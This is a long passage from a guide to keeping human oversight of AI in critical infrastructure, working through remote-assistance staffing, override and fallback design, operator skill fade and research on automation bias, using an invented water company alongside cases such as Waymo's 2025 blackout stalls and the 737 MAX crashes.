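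Those dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo's help. Between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m., they called its hotline for emergency services 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, including one call that lasted 53 minutes. SFMTA believes they spent most of the total time on hold. The crew of the blocked ambulance needed the hotline when Waymo was busiest, because the blackout had caused both the blockage and Waymo's heavy workload.

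Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually bypassed the queue. He said he called a Waymo chief executive that day to ask for the immediate removal of the cars, as The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported. A smaller emergency had exposed the same weakness six months earlier. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the hotline without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text from the mayor.

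### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo's first account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, attributed the delays to a "concentrated spike" in requests. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings evidently went well. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation rule as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting it to a larger fleet.

Waymo then made two technical changes. A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context to ask fewer questions. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, a Waymo product director said that cars in a regional outage no longer needed to contact remote assistance about dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December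 power outage*). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, adds that Waymo apologised, gave its hotline staff more training and created a system for ranking operational problems by urgency.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the event looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the outage showed the need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

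In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that a company that sorts and assigns queued requests badly could suffer delays far greater than its shortage of staff would explain. Some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each car as a separate case can't easily set that order. Smith was speculating, and also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the advice they received. Waymo's later account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded, but the company has not released enough data to show how well it managed the queue.

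Koopman's advice to suspend earlier is sound, although it would not have cleared the streets at once. The city received most of its reports after the suspension, when the cars still had to drive back past the same dark signals. An alert based on the backlog, like Waymo's new one, would have gone off at about 5 p.m., minutes before the ambulance set out. The widespread signal failures gave warning several hours earlier.

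Waymo's fix for blackouts may not help when something else stops many cars at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that holiday gridlock in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Waymo paused service in the city in November because several cars could not get through flooded streets, the same week that California ordered its cars off the state's freeways.

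The city's transportation agency, SFMTA, wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and wants companies to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address. At the March hearing, Waymo declined to say how many remote staff it had per car or when it would increase capacity, which makes it hard for the city to judge whether the changes are sufficient.

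### What California now requires

California has since made staffing for the worst day a legal duty. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a law signed on 30 September 2026 requires driverless-car companies to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions their own planning identifies. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately to every request. The law takes effect in July 2028 and sets no fixed ratio of staff to cars.

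A requirement to respond immediately to every request is very expensive to meet literally. For the invented company's storm, Erlang C gives a mean wait of about 80 seconds with 12 reviewers, but 45% of requests would still have to wait, and about 3% would with 17 reviewers. The cheapest way to comply is therefore to have the machines send fewer requests, which is safe only if they can operate without a reviewer's answer.

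Before the bill passed, the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* criticised it for replacing performance requirements with arbitrary prescriptions. That objection applies less to the staffing rule in the final law, which lets each company decide how to comply. The exemption for mobile network failures outside the company's control is a more practical weakness. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the December blackout knocked out mobile networks as well as traffic signals. In a similar emergency, a company might be unable to answer and have no legal duty to do so.

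### Comparing the remedies

A company can add people, change the order of their work, reduce the number of questions, or set up the equipment to operate without an answer. The figures below show how each remedy would work on its own in the hypothetical storm.

| Remedy | Effect in the storm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surge staff | Twelve reviewers bring the mean wait down to about 80 seconds | Ten extra trained people must start quickly |
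| Priority queue | Ten urgent referrals an hour wait about 6 minutes each | The other 90 an hour still pile up |
| One answer for many cases | If 70 of every 100 referrals share a cause, 30 an hour remain | A wrong answer affects many sites |
| Safe default on time-out | Sites stop depending on a late answer | Stored water eventually runs out |
| Early suspension of the AI | Referrals from the AI stop | Older controls and staff must cope in bad conditions |

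**Surge staff.** At the $100 an hour the company pays for a reviewer's time, keeping ten extra reviewers on shift around the clock would cost $8.8 million a year, and they would have almost nothing to do on most days. On-call staff are much cheaper but arrive late. If ten of them took an hour to start work, 80 referrals would already be waiting, and the enlarged team would need another four hours to clear them. Staff who can work securely from home would start sooner, unless the storm had cut off their power too.

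**Priority queues.** Reviewers should take the most urgent referrals first. Alarm engineers commonly rank alarms by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond, as NIH's *Alarm Management* (2022) describes. If 10 of the 100 referrals an hour are urgent, they use half the two reviewers' capacity and wait about six minutes on average. The method fails if urgent referrals alone exceed 20 an hour. Priorities also need constant updating, because a reservoir with four hours of water left is routine now but will be an emergency in three and a half hours. For reservoirs, the company can set priorities using the time remaining, which its rate-of-change trigger already calculates.

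One answer can resolve many related referrals, as with Waymo's regional blackout marking. If 70 of the invented company's 100 referrals an hour are about whether to trust demand readings distorted by the same power cut, a supervisor can answer them all with one instruction. The remaining 30 an hour would still be too many for two reviewers, but four could handle them with a mean wait of about three minutes. The company would need two extra people instead of ten.

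A group answer is the most efficient remedy and the easiest to misuse, since one careless answer could repeat a mistake at 70 sites. The company already requires two people to widen the AI's permissions, and it applies the same rule to any group answer that lets the AI proceed. Each answer covers a named area and expires after an hour. Staff apply it to five sites first, check the results, and then extend it in batches of fewer than 40 so that the limit on sending the same command to many sites still works.

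**Safe defaults on time-out.** The invented company's AI already stops at a site if nobody answers in time, and driverless vehicles have similar defaults. Aurora (2026) says its driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if they received no answer. Waymo designs its cars to find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In the blackout, however, some cars stayed at the junction waiting for a late answer. Engineers who plan only for a broken connection can miss this case, because the connection may be working while the person at the other end is busy.

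Waiting also has to be safe where it happens. A stationary car is harmless in a parking bay but can block an ambulance in a traffic lane. At the invented company, float switches make it safe to wait for an answer about a pump, but the outlet valve at a treatment works can safely stay closed for only four hours, so someone still has to act within that time.

**Early suspension.** Unlike Waymo, which could stop accepting passengers, a water company can't stop supplying water, but it can suspend the AI and return its sites to conventional control. This would raise its electricity bills and perhaps produce more ordinary alarms. Suspending one district at a time keeps the extra work manageable. Zoox, another driverless taxi company, takes less drastic steps. It told Senator Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, when necessary, makes fewer cars available, brings in more staff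 or moves work to another centre.

The company needs to decide in advance when to suspend the AI, because a supervisor will be tempted to wait and see during a storm. The length of the queue is a useful trigger. On normal days, the queue would hold five or more referrals for a total of less than an hour per year. In the storm, it reaches five in under four minutes. An alert at five would raise few false alarms and still give early warning.

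### A plan for the storm

The invented company combines the remedies, starting with safe defaults because they work even if nobody answers the phone. When five referrals are waiting, an alert goes to the shift supervisor and to two on-call reviewers, who must start work within 30 minutes. The supervisor and one of the reviewers on shift look for a shared cause while the other reviewer handles the most urgent referrals.

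Suppose they issue a group answer 15 minutes into the storm. By then about 23 referrals are waiting, because only one reviewer has been clearing them. The answer resolves 70% of these and leaves about seven. The queue grows to nine or ten by the time the on-call reviewers start, and the four reviewers then clear it in just under an hour. Without the plan, the queue would reach 120 referrals by 90 minutes into the storm.

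The plan depends heavily on the referrals sharing a cause. If they have many different causes, four reviewers can clear only 40 of the 100 an hour. The supervisor therefore suspends the AI in the affected districts if 20 referrals are still waiting after the group answer, or if the two people can't agree on an answer within 15 minutes. If the forecast predicts a severe storm, the supervisor can suspend the AI before the first referral arrives.

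Fire crews and hospitals get a separate phone line, answered by someone who does not review AI decisions. That person can see the state of every site and has the authority to order the AI to stop. The company rehearses the whole plan twice a year. Each rehearsal uses recorded storm data and includes at least one on-call reviewer who fails to log in.

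## Build an override and a fallback that work

The storm plan assumes that a supervisor can suspend the AI and that the water will keep flowing afterwards. Overriding an AI takes several steps, and a person can complete most of them and still prevent no harm.

### The six steps of an override

Suppose the invented company's AI mistakes a surge in demand for a burst and partly closes a valve on a trunk main, leaving the hospital downstream to rely on its own tank. Someone must notice the closure, recognize that it is a mistake, decide to reverse it, send the command, confirm that the valve has opened, and keep the supply steady until the AI can safely resume control.

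| Step | What the design must provide | How the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm from a sensor the AI doesn't control | The AI ranks the alarm too low for anyone to see |
| Understand | The AI's command, the readings behind it and an independent reading | The operator sees only the AI's summary |
| Decide | Written authority and a clear condition for stopping | The operator waits for a manager |
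| Act | One control that stops the AI at a site, in a district or everywhere | The AI repeats its command, or the operator stops the wrong system |
| Confirm | A measurement of the valve's position and the flow through it | The screen shows only that the command went out |
| Hold a safe state | Conventional controls that take over at once | Nothing is running the site |

If each of the six steps succeeded 98% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only about 89% of the time (0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89).

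CISA and its co-authors suggest training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. For the trunk main, that could mean checking a pressure gauge that the burst detector doesn't use, or calling a crew working nearby. The confirmation step also needs an independent source, which the panel light at Three Mile Island lacked.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, involved failures at the later steps. Fixed-rule flight software called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor gave a false reading. On the Lion Air flight in October 2018, the pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, but the software kept activating again. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the crew cut power to the motor that adjusts the tail, which stopped MCAS but also disabled the motor they needed to undo its changes. According to the preliminary report by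 Ethiopia's accident investigators, the crew found they couldn't make the adjustment by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

An override should therefore stay in force until a person cancels it, and leave that person with every control needed to reverse the AI's actions. The invented company's stop control blocks the AI's commands to the trunk main but keeps the valve's motor powered.

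### Keep the stop function and limits separate from the AI

A stop button is useless if it only sends a message to the software that has failed. It is also unreliable if the message travels over the same network as the AI's commands, or through the supplier's cloud, because one fault could then disable both the AI and the stop button.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows what can happen when recovery tools depend on the system they are meant to repair. During routine maintenance, an engineer's command disconnected the company's data centres from one another. A bug stopped an audit tool from blocking the command. The failure also disabled many of the internal tools engineers normally use to investigate, as Santosh Janardhan of Facebook explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). The separate network for emergency access was down too, so the company had to send engineers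 to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them further.

CISA and its co-authors note that some OT devices now contain AI that may need an internet connection to work. They advise companies to ask whether a product can run on site without continuous access to the supplier's cloud. They also want contracts to give the company control over disabling AI features and to specify when it can do so.

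At the invented company, the control room sends each site a permission signal over a radio link that the AI doesn't use. The site's controller accepts AI commands only while it receives the signal. If someone presses stop or the radio fails, the signal ends and conventional controls take over within 30 seconds. But a radio fault shuts out the AI even when it is working properly. If each of the 120 links failed once a month, the company would lose the AI at about four sites a day. That is acceptable only if the fallback works well.

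Operating limits also need to be separate from both the AI and the supplier's updates. Physical limits are harder to bypass than software ones. A dosing pump that can deliver at most 4.8 kilograms of chlorine an hour can't add more than 4 milligrams per litre at the invented waterworks' usual flow of 1,200 cubic metres an hour. But if the flow halves while the pump runs at full speed, the dose doubles to 8 milligrams per litre. The company still needs a separate controller that lowers the maximum pump speed when the flow drops.

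### A simple controller behind a complex one

The float switches in the company's reservoirs are a basic version of a design called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the equipment because it performs better. The backup is a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly because it does so little. Switching logic monitors the equipment and transfers control to the simple controller while it can still handle the situation. Sha cites the Boeing 777, which backs up its normal flight controller with a secondary one based on the older 747's control laws.

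With this design, engineers have to prove only that the simple controller can recover from any state in which it might take over, not that the complex controller is right. This kind of proof is much easier for a reservoir pump than for a learned model.

The difficult part is choosing when to switch. Suppose customers draw 900 cubic metres an hour from a reservoir while the AI wrongly keeps its pumps off. The switching logic checks the level every minute, and the standby pump takes five minutes to reach its full flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour. In the worst case, customers use 90 cubic metres in the six minutes before the pump catches up (900 × 6 ÷ 60). The switch must therefore operate while at least 90 cubic metres of usable water remain. The company sets the threshold at 200 cubic metres to allow for a slow start.

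If a burst drains 3,000 cubic metres an hour, the standby pump can't keep up however early it starts, so the company needs a different protection, such as closing the main. Simplex also relies on its sensors. If the AI's level sensor sticks at "full", switching logic that reads the same sensor will fail too, but a float switch with its own wiring will still work.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends a broader version of this approach called "bounded deployment", which combines narrow permissions, isolation and human approval with a way to return to an earlier state. It also points out that security researchers often assume they can test AI offline, whereas infrastructure companies must keep the service running and have few opportunities for tests. The invented company deals with this by testing the switch to conventional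 control at one site at a time, when that site's reservoir is full.

### Transfer control without a jolt

Switching between two controllers can cause harm even when both work properly. If the AI is running a pump at 80% speed and someone left the manual dial at 30%, switching to manual will cut the flow abruptly. Engineers prevent this with "bumpless transfer", in which the inactive control continuously copies the active one's setting. When the operator takes over, the pump stays at 80% until the operator changes it.

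Conventional controllers can cause a delayed version of the same problem. Many respond to accumulated past error as well as present error. Suppose the AI deliberately keeps a reservoir 20 centimetres below the controller's target for ten hours to save electricity. If the standby controller adds up the error during that time, it will respond to all ten hours of it when it takes over, and may run the pump at full speed long after the level has recovered. The controller should stop accumulating error while the AI is in charge.

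The person taking over also needs time to catch up. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that process operators often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone taking over from a failed AI doesn't have that time, so the invented company's transfer screen shows the current settings, the AI's most recent commands, any action still in progress, and how long each reservoir will last if nobody acts.

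### How much credit a human response deserves

Safety engineers in the process industries often use layer-of-protection analysis to decide whether a hazard needs more protection. They estimate how often a dangerous event would occur without protection, then multiply by the chance that each independent layer fails when needed:

harm per year = dangerous events per year × chance layer 1 fails × chance layer 2 fails

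Analysts commonly assume that a person's response to an alarm will fail one time in ten. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in these industries, limits the credit for any protection that runs through the ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk. That limit covers most alarms, because they run through that system, but the standard doesn't prescribe the one-in-ten figure for people. Some companies claim a lower failure rate for simple, well-practised actions when there is plenty of time, but they need good evidence for it.

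Suppose one of the invented company's treatment works would have one dangerous chlorine overdose a year without protection. The company can rely on an operator, an interlock (a device that automatically blocks a dangerous action), or both. The interlock here is the valve that closes the outlet when the chlorine reading is unsafe, and it fails 0.5% of the time.

| Protection | Calculation | Overdoses reaching customers per year | Average interval |
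|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 years |
| Interlock alone | 1 × 0.005 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| Both, if independent | 1 × 0.1 × 0.005 | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| Both, if one in five interlock failures also silences the alarm | 0.001 + (0.004 × 0.1) | 0.0014 | About 700 years |

The 2,000-year figure assumes that the operator and the interlock fail for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same chlorine analyser, a single fault can make them both fail, as in the last row. If every interlock failure also silenced the alarm, the operator would add no protection and the interval would fall to 200 years. An AI that caused the overdose can't count as a layer of protection against it, and neither can an operator who would hear about it only from the AI.

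Even a one-in-ten failure rate is too optimistic for the operator at this works, because chlorine dosing fails the time test. A cautious analyst would therefore give the operator no credit and use only the interlock's failure probability of 0.005. If ten works each had one dangerous event a year, an overdose would reach customers of one of them about once every 20 years. The company might reasonably add a second interlock with its own analyser.

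The interlock's failure rate also depends on how often staff test it. Suppose the valve develops a hidden fault once every 100 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each fault then goes undetected for an average of six months, so the chance that the valve won't work when needed is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If staff tested it every four years, the chance would rise to 2%.

### When "off" is not a safe state

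Stopping equipment suddenly can be dangerous. When a valve stops water moving at 1 metre per second in a steel main, the pressure rises by about 10 bar if the valve closes quickly, which can burst the pipe. Engineers calculate this by multiplying the water's density, the speed of a pressure wave and the change in the water's speed:

1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals, or 10 bar

A valve closes too quickly if it shuts before a pressure wave can travel to the far end of the pipe and back, which takes ten seconds in a 5-kilometre main. An emergency control that shuts the valve that fast could therefore cause the burst it was meant to contain.

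Some processes remain dangerous after a successful shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. Their fuel kept producing heat, and three of the reactors melted down after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

The right response can also depend on something the machine hasn't detected. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually a sensible default, but the car hadn't detected the person underneath it.

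The invented company therefore records what happens when the AI stops, and how long the result is safe, for each action in its register.

| Action | What happens when the AI stops | How long that is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule pumps | Float switches run the pumps | Indefinitely, at a higher power cost |
| Change the chlorine dose | A conventional controller keeps the dose in proportion to the flow | Until the river water changes, or 4 hours if the outlet valve closes |
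| Partly close a trunk main | The valve stays where it is | 10 minutes if it is open during a burst, 120 if it closed by mistake |
| Book a pump out for maintenance | Draft bookings stay unconfirmed | Several days |
| Return a treatment works to supply | The outlet stays closed | 4 hours |

Only pump scheduling has a fallback that can run indefinitely without a person's decision. For the trunk main, neither an open nor a closed valve is always safe, so a supervisor has to find out whether there is a burst.

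Without the AI, two reviewers working around the clock could handle only 16% of its usual decisions, so conventional automation must handle the rest or make them unnecessary. CISA and its co-authors say AI-enabled processes should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, but at this company manual control alone would fail on the first day.

### Keep people able to run the service

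Bainbridge mainly argued that automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the routine parts and leave people whatever they couldn't automate. Operators then spend most of their time watching, which people do poorly when little happens, and lose the skills they will need when the system fails. They also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so they need more skill than they did when they ran the plant every day. Bainbridge added that early automated plants benefited from operators who had learned by running plants manually, experience that later generations wouldn't have.

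Studies of pilots suggest that some skills fade faster than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. A control-room operator might remember how to start a pump but struggle to judge which of 120 sites needs one running.

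More recent evidence from medicine involves AI directly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after it. That is a large drop over a few months, but the study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of it. The study also provides little evidence about how long the decline lasts or whether practice would reverse it.

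CISA and its co-authors warn that OT staff may lose the manual skills they need when AI fails. They recommend training and clear operating procedures, and say that keeping people involved in decisions can help maintain skills. That involvement may help less than it seems to, because a person who approves the AI's pump schedules gets little practice at making them.

Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to let operators control the process by hand for a short time on each shift, with simulator practice as an alternative. The invented company divides its sites into 12 districts of ten and switches the AI off in one district for four hours each week. Operators schedule the pumps themselves, with the float switches still active in case of mistakes. They also work without the AI's forecasts, because judging the situation is probably the skill most at risk. With five shift teams, each team does about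 ten drills a year.

The drills cover 2,080 site-hours a year (10 sites × 4 hours × 52 weeks). If manual scheduling adds $30 per site per hour in electricity costs, the drills cost $62,400 a year. That is about three times the cost of one bad pump schedule, so the drills would be poor value if they prevented only isolated mistakes. They are much easier to justify as preparation for a fault at every site.

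For each drill, the company records how long the team takes to get all ten sites steady and whether anyone uses the AI's output despite the rules. It ends the drill early if a reservoir reaches its low-level alarm. A four-hour drill in one district can't reveal every problem that a longer outage would, such as tired staff or a procedure that depends on an AI forecast for the next day, so once a year the company runs the drill across the whole network for 24 hours, in mild weather and with extra staff on call.

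Simulators are better for rare and dangerous faults, but engineers can simulate only the faults they think of. Facebook's regular rehearsals of major failures helped it restore services safely after its 2021 outage, but it had never simulated losing the whole network connecting its data centres. Its staff had to bring services back gradually, because a sudden rise of tens of megawatts in electricity use could have damaged equipment or caused another failure. For the same reason, the invented company practises the return to AI control in its drills and returns sites in small groups.

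### Montana's law and later proposals

Montana came close to requiring a working fallback by law. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to any critical infrastructure facility that AI controlled "in whole or in part". The company using the AI would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have had to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause, and to conduct an annual test of its plan for operating without the AI.

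Legislators removed all three duties before the governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025. The enacted version, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The company must develop this policy "after deploying the system", so AI could be controlling a waterworks before any policy exists. The Act sets no deadline for writing the policy and doesn't require anyone to test it. A plan prepared under federal requirements also satisfies the duty.

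The Act covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act doesn't define. It excludes AI intended for a "narrow procedural task", which might exempt a pump scheduler. Summaries of the law can mislead on this point. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), for example, still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

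The main purpose of Montana's Act is to limit government restrictions on computing, and other states have mostly copied that part. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill from a conservative group of state legislators, lets governments restrict computing to ensure that infrastructure companies develop a risk policy, among other reasons, but imposes no duty on the companies itself. By May 2026, legislators had proposed similar bills in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia, but only Montana's had become law, according to Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026). One New Hampshire bill has since failed, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

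Two California bills went further on human control, and both stalled. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) describes a bill that would have required state agencies running critical infrastructure to have a person approve every AI action in advance. If advance approval would substantially disrupt the system, the agency could review the AI's actions periodically instead. A committee held the bill on 13 August 2026. The exception is sensible for fast decisions, but periodic review can't stop an action that causes harm within minutes. The bill also didn't require a fallback.

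The second bill, SB 1011, covered electric and gas utilities. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *SB 1011* (2026) explains that the original version required utilities to let qualified staff override or modify an AI system's output. GovBuddy's *SB 1011* (2026) shows that later amendments left the details to the state's utilities commission. The amendments kept a requirement for enough staff to make human review meaningful, but dropped explicit protection for reviewers who reject the AI's output. The bill moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that in September, California's governor ordered state agencies to draft AI safety rules that include a "kill switch".

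The EU's requirement that people be able to stop high-risk AI safely does not yet apply to infrastructure, so the invented company adopts as its own policy the three duties that Montana removed. It replaces "a reasonable amount of time" with the time available for each action in its register. The head of network operations signs off the results of the annual test.

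## Test whether people catch the AI's errors

The invented company's annual test checks whether water keeps flowing when the AI is off, but not whether anyone would notice that the AI needed to be switched off. The company's cost rule for referrals assumes that reviewers catch 80% of wrong changes, but the company has no evidence yet for that figure.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without checking it enough. It can cause errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an operator might overlook a falling reservoir level that the AI hasn't flagged. Automation bias can also cause errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving an excessive chlorine dose.

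Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a machine's advice and rely on their own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. By the paper's account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

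Training staff to distrust the AI may reduce one of these mistakes and increase the other, so a company has to measure both. It should also expect more automation bias as the AI improves. Lyell and Coiera reported in a 2016 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### What experiments on oversight have found

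In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the key events. Those with a very reliable aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to flag them. They also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

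The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Control rooms should therefore make rejecting a pump schedule as quick as approving it. If a rejection requires a written explanation and an approval takes one click, tired reviewers will approve more.

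People can also work hard at checking and still miss faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote software. Participants ran tests and inspected the results, but some defects caused no visible error, and nobody ran the check that would have revealed them. Participants were about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely. A company therefore can't judge its reviewers by how long they spend on a case or how sure they feel.

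Training may help people catch an AI's errors. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy a target-identification task, then offered them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to misplaced trust or distrust than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This could be because the cadets study both AI and high-stakes decisions, or because of differences between the cadets and the public in who volunteers for a survey or chooses a military career. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

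Some of the strongest evidence of automation bias may be due to who took part in the experiments. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing something close to their real jobs found much weaker evidence of bias, and these included all four studies that found none. This is somewhat reassuring for infrastructure companies, although even experts may become less careful after seeing an AI make thousands of correct decisions.

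*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes oversight research more broadly for consisting mostly of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments. Simulated control rooms come closer to the real work. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated formaldehyde plant with four groups of 23 people, where each group had a different level of support. One group had no system for reducing unnecessary alarms, while another had an AI that supported decisions. An earlier experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024), used a similar simulator to compare people with and without AI suggestions.

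The invented company can copy this design in its own training simulator. It needs a group that works without the AI, because otherwise it can't tell whether the AI made people miss a fault or the fault was just hard to see. The participants in the four-group experiment were mostly chemical engineers, and their average age was 25, so the company should test its own operators rather than rely on a catch rate measured in other people.

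### Whether people and AI do better together

Reviewers who catch some errors may still introduce others. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative value means the combination did worse.

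The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 results from 106 experiments | 1,955 results from 420 papers |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35, from 171 results |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The 2024 analysis found that the combination outperformed both when people were better alone (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

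Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying bird photos, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

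Later work has qualified the 2024 result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 papers in that analysis and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn, for example by never telling them whether their decisions were right. Experiments that gave such feedback seemed to have better results, but the evidence is tentative.

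The 2026 analysis supports the original finding with mostly new studies, but AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The results also varied greatly between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation that other features of those experiments might explain.

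A reviewer can lower accuracy and still save money, even though these averages suggest that people shouldn't routinely second-guess an AI that schedules pumps better than they do. Suppose the invented company's reviewers see 1,000 schedules, of which 10 are wrong. They catch eight of these but reject 20 good ones, so wrong decisions rise from 10 to 22. A bad schedule costs $20,000 and a wrongly rejected one $2,000, so the cost of errors falls from $200,000 to $80,000. After paying $40,000 for the reviews, the company saves $80,000. Experiments that count every error equally wouldn't measure this saving.

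### When people overrule the wrong advice

People can reject much of an AI's advice without removing its faults. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals earned more if they chose a job applicant who had done well at adding numbers in an earlier exercise, or a borrower who had repaid a loan in one.

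The researchers gave one group no AI, a second group a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third group a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. They told the third group that relying on the AI could lead to discrimination.

Participants followed the generic AI and the fair AI equally often. Without AI, they had tended to favour women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the European Commission's policy research group, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

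Participants often ignored the AI even when it clearly favored one applicant, although most would have earned more by following it. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The generic AI still influenced enough decisions to change the overall result. In interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

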